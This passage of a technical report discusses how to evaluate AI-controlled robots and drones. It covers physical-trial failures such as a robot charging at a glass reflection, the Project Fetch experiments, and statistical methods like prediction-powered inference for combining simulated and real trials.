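The policies in these studies were all vision-language-action models or other networks trained to move robots. General-purpose language models never controlled the robot and served mainly as judges, as GPT-4o did in RoboWorld. The high correlations therefore don't show that a world model would correctly rank GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 as robot controllers.

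These world models take precise robot movements several times a second, so a controller would have to translate the tested model's commands, such as "pick up the cup", into those movements. The evaluator would also have to generate extra frames to represent the tested model's delay in responding.

Tasks that involve finding information are harder to simulate with a world model. In the sign-reading mission, the letters aren't legible in the first image, so the world model would have to make them up, and there would be no correct text to check the report against. The evaluator would have to supply close-up images of the sign or use a simulator that already contains its text. World models are better suited to tasks where the first image shows everything that matters, such as moving objects on a table.

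## What physical trials add and how to combine them with simulation

Physical trials can expose problems that nobody thought to simulate. In a real-world version of Embody's "Find the X" task, Grok 4.1 Fast had to steer a robot dog to an overturned table. The robot started with its back to the table, facing a glass door. Under the model's control, it charged at the table's reflection in the glass, and someone stopped it before it could do any damage. A simulator produces this failure only if its designer thinks to add a glass door and the renderer draws the reflection convincingly.

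Berman and colleagues ran this test with the same type of quadruped as in their simulations. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 saw a small waste bin to the left of the crosshair on its camera image and concluded it was out of the way. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres before someone intervened. In simulation, the crosshair had hardly changed the average score, so that score did not show that a model might misread the crosshair this way.

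No model completed one loop of the office corridors using only the camera, whatever software or help the researchers provided. Some models passed an opening without detecting it. Others incorrectly judged that they had already turned into a corridor, or overshot a turn and went back the way they had come.

Berman and colleagues say the physical runs generally agreed with the simulated ones. Stopping more than a metre short of the table, for example, was a common failure in both. But they could do only one physical run at a time, so they did few and published no success rates for them. Their results therefore suggest that models fail in similar ways in both settings, but don't show that they fail equally often.

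### Project Fetch

Project Fetch, another Anthropic experiment, used only real robot dogs. In August 2025, Ilie and colleagues randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Only one team could use Claude. Each team had a day to connect to its robot, get data from its camera and lidar (a laser distance sensor), write a program to drive it and make it fetch a beach ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself.

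The team without Claude still hadn't connected to its robot by lunch. Incorrect information online had led the team to reject the easiest way to connect, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. A simulator usually comes with a working connection, so a simulated version of the experiment would have left out one of the hardest steps.

The team with Claude made mistakes that were easier to notice in a real room. It told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. It also trained a detector to find its green ball, but the detector failed when the ball lay on green artificial grass.

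In June 2026, Ilie and colleagues reported three trials in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone, except that a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The model took 9 minutes 35 seconds for the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361. Most of these tasks involve getting software to work, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the model controls a moving robot.

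Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. People using a handheld controller had managed this by watching where the ball rolled and adjusting the next push.

The difference in speed is too large to be chance, but three trials are weak evidence of reliability. A model with a true success rate of 37% would succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time.

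### What physical trials cost

An evaluator needs about 356 independent trials of each policy to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one, according to *Physical AI* (2026). This assumes a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The wheeled robot that Kadian and colleagues tested averaged six minutes per run. At that rate, 356 trials take about 36 hours per policy, plus the time to reset the room.

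Most studies report only 20 to 40 real trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 stated how many trials they ran. Evaluators can run fewer trials with a sequential test, which lets them stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* cites one that needs up to 32% fewer trials for the same reliability.

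Somebody also has to watch each trial and be ready to stop the robot. Evaluators should decide beforehand how to count these interventions, just as they should for simulator faults. Discarding the run in which Grok charged at the door, for example, would inflate its success rate. A nervous operator can lower the rate by stopping runs that would have succeeded.

Real conditions also never repeat exactly. Trials that share an operator or run back to back may not be independent, in which case 356 trials provide less information than the calculation assumes.

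### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

An evaluator can use a small number of real trials to measure the simulator's error and then correct a much larger number of simulated ones. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The evaluator draws cases at random from the situations of interest, such as combinations of room, target and starting position, and simulates all of them. For n of the cases, the evaluator also runs the real trial. If Y is a real outcome and f a simulated one, both 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

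estimate = average of f over N simulated cases + average of (Y − f) over n paired cases

Suppose a drone succeeds in 18 of 30 real flights (60%). In simulation, it succeeds in 21 of the same 30 cases (70%) and in 680 of 1,000 others (68%). The simulation overstates success by 10 percentage points on the paired cases, so the estimated real success rate is 68% − 10% = 58%. This is slightly below the 60% observed in real flights because the drone's simulated success rate was 2 points higher on the 30 paired cases than on the other 1,000.

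The correction removes the simulator's average bias, however large it is. It also adds random error, because 30 pairs measure that bias imprecisely. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the estimate, is

standard error = √(Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n)

If real and simulated outcomes have the same variance σ² and their correlation across paired cases is ρ, then Var(Y − f) = 2σ²(1 − ρ). For a success rate of 60%, σ² is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With n = 30 and N = 1,000:

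Real trials alone: √(0.24 / 30) ≈ 0.089
ρ = 0.8: √(0.24 / 1,000 + 0.096 / 30) ≈ 0.059
ρ = 0.3: √(0.24 / 1,000 + 0.336 / 30) ≈ 0.107

With a correlation of 0.8, the 95% margin of error shrinks from about 18 points to 11, a margin that would take 70 real flights to reach without the simulator. With a correlation of 0.3, it grows to 21 points, so ignoring the simulator would have been better. In this example, the simulator reduces the margin only when the correlation is above about 0.52.

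Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the simulator a weight λ:

estimate = average of Y + λ × (average of f over N cases − average of f over n cases)

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 uses only the real trials. The best weight is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

In the example, this is 0.78 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.29 for a correlation of 0.3. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the variance that results from the best weight:

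variance = (σ² / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

The table applies both versions to the same example. The last column gives the number of real trials needed to get the same precision without a simulator.

| Paired correlation | Same outcome in both | Standard error, weight of 1 | Standard error, best weight | Equivalent real trials, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 0.127 | 0.089 | 30 |
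| 0.3 | 66% | 0.107 | 0.085 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.091 | 0.078 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.059 | 0.055 | 79 |

With the best weight, a poor simulator no longer does harm, but it hardly helps. More simulation can't make up for a low correlation. Even with a correlation of 0.8, going from 1,000 simulated cases to a million would lower the standard error only from 0.055 to 0.054.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same few pairs, which adds some error that the table leaves out. The pairs also have to be a random sample of the cases. If the evaluator flies only the easy cases, the correction will be wrong for the hard ones. If no case includes a glass door, the estimate applies only to places without glass doors.

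The correlation here is across different cases for one system, whereas the correlations of around 0.9 reported for simulators such as SIMPLER are across the average scores of different systems. A simulator can rank systems perfectly and still predict poorly which flights a particular drone will fail.

### SureSim's results

Badithela and colleagues applied this method, which they called SureSim, to a real robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items, and used software to generate a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the additional simulations, they used more than 2,000 objects from an existing collection. They tested two policies. One was a small network that had been trained to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on the other objects. The other was π0, a vision-language-action model adapted to putting seven objects into a box. Scores ranged from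 0 to 1, with partial credit for grasping the object.

Each experiment used 60 paired evaluations at a time:

| Policy | Paired correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
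| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, 700 additional simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. A saving of 25% means that 60 evaluations gave the precision of about 80. The variances in the table would suggest a saving of over 40%, but Badithela and colleagues use a cautious method whose intervals remain valid for small samples. They also tested the intervals from *Sim2Val*, using one simulator in place of the real world so that they knew the true average. Those intervals could miss it more often than they should, especially as the number of simulations grew.

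In the last experiment, π0 almost always succeeded, so its real scores varied very little. The simulator produced more failures, and they didn't coincide with the real ones. SureSim gives the simulator its full weight, and here the difference between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores. Reliable systems generally have this problem. For example, a drone that succeeds in 98% of flights will probably fail once or not at all in 30 paired flights, which is too few failures to show whether the simulator can predict them.

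### Why paired outcomes often disagree

A robot can succeed and then fail from what looks like the same starting position. Suppose a drone has a 90% chance of success in half of the cases and a 30% chance in the other half, or 60% overall. A perfect simulator would have the right chance in every case, but a single simulated flight and a single real one would correlate at only 0.375, because each outcome is partly luck. Giving the simulated results full weight in the combined estimate would produce a standard error of 0.101, which is worse than using real flights alone.

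The evaluator can average out the simulator's random variation by simulating each case many times, which lowers the standard error in this example to 0.071. Badithela and colleagues similarly ran 20 simulations from slightly different positions around each real starting point. They also gave the policy the same random seed in simulation and the real world, and adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible.

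The real scores for the tomato policy were also averages. Each of its 60 evaluations combined five attempts with the same object, so the experiment used 300 physical attempts. The correlation of 0.70 applies to these averages and would probably be lower for single attempts. Anyone planning to fly 30 single missions with a language model, whose answers also vary from run to run, should expect a lower correlation.

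Pairing also requires a simulated copy of each real case. The real DroneCATS flights couldn't be paired with its simulated ones because the rooms, targets and arrival distances differed. Building the copies takes work, but *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a robot-arm benchmark that does this by reconstructing the real scene in 3D.

Two newer methods don't need exact pairs. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict real results from whatever related data exist, such as simulations, tests of earlier versions or results from other places. It then corrects those predictions using a separate set of real trials. In driving and robot-arm tests, this reduced the variance by up to 38.4%, equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many real trials.

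In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) use a collection of simulators to place bets against candidate values for the success rate before each real trial. A bet wins when real results contradict the value. The method rules out a value once the bets against it have won enough, and the remaining values form an interval. Only real outcomes count as evidence, so bad simulators widen the interval but don't invalidate it. The evaluator can check the interval after every trial and stop at any time.

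With 30 or fewer real trials, the intervals were about 32% narrower than those of comparable methods. However, many of the "simulators" in these tests were assumed averages and variances unrelated to the robot, so part of the gain comes from the betting method rather than from simulating the robot well.

All of these methods treat the tested system as a black box, so they should also work for general-purpose language models. But the robot experiments described here used trained policies and conventional controllers, so it is still unknown how well paired simulated and physical outcomes correlate when a language model flies a drone.

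### A staged design

A sensible test programme starts with static questions, continues in simulation and then adds real hardware step by step. Static questions screen out models that can't read a sign or locate a car in a photograph. Simulated episodes show which remaining models can complete the mission and which changes to the prompt or controls help.

The third stage is hardware-in-the-loop testing. The drone's real computer and autopilot sit on a bench, connected to a simulator that sends them camera images and sensor readings and receives their motor commands. The simulator has to run in real time. If the model runs on a company's servers, the test should include the real network connection. This stage can reveal slow replies, overheating, lost messages and commands in the wrong units without risking a crash. The surroundings are still simulated, though, so it can't reveal a misleading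 reflection or an unexpected gust.

Physical trials should begin with a few exploratory runs at low speed to find surprises, with someone ready to stop the drone. In the Drone-Bench flight, for example, a single run exposed the effects of a faulty map. After these runs, the evaluator can draw cases at random for the paired trials that estimate the success rate. The exploratory runs shouldn't count towards that estimate, because the evaluator chose them for a different purpose.

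Some claims need only the early stages:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This model isn't worth testing further | Static questions and a few simulated episodes |
| The new version is better than the old one | Simulation that has matched real results on similar tasks |
| The model replies fast enough on the drone's own computer | Hardware in the loop |
| The model can do this task in the real world | One recorded physical success |
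| The model succeeds in about 60% of real cases | Randomly chosen physical trials, with paired simulations if they correlate well |
| Serious accidents are rare | Hundreds of physical trials or closely monitored use |

Simulation saves the least effort on the last claim, because even a few hundred real flights will include almost no accidents to compare with the simulated ones.

Evaluators can also turn a surprise in one physical run into a simulated test for every model. After Grok charged at the reflection, for example, they could add glass doors to the simulated building and run all the candidates through it. A model that charges at the simulated glass fails without putting a robot at risk, but a model that avoids it still needs a trial with a real door, since a real reflection may be more convincing.
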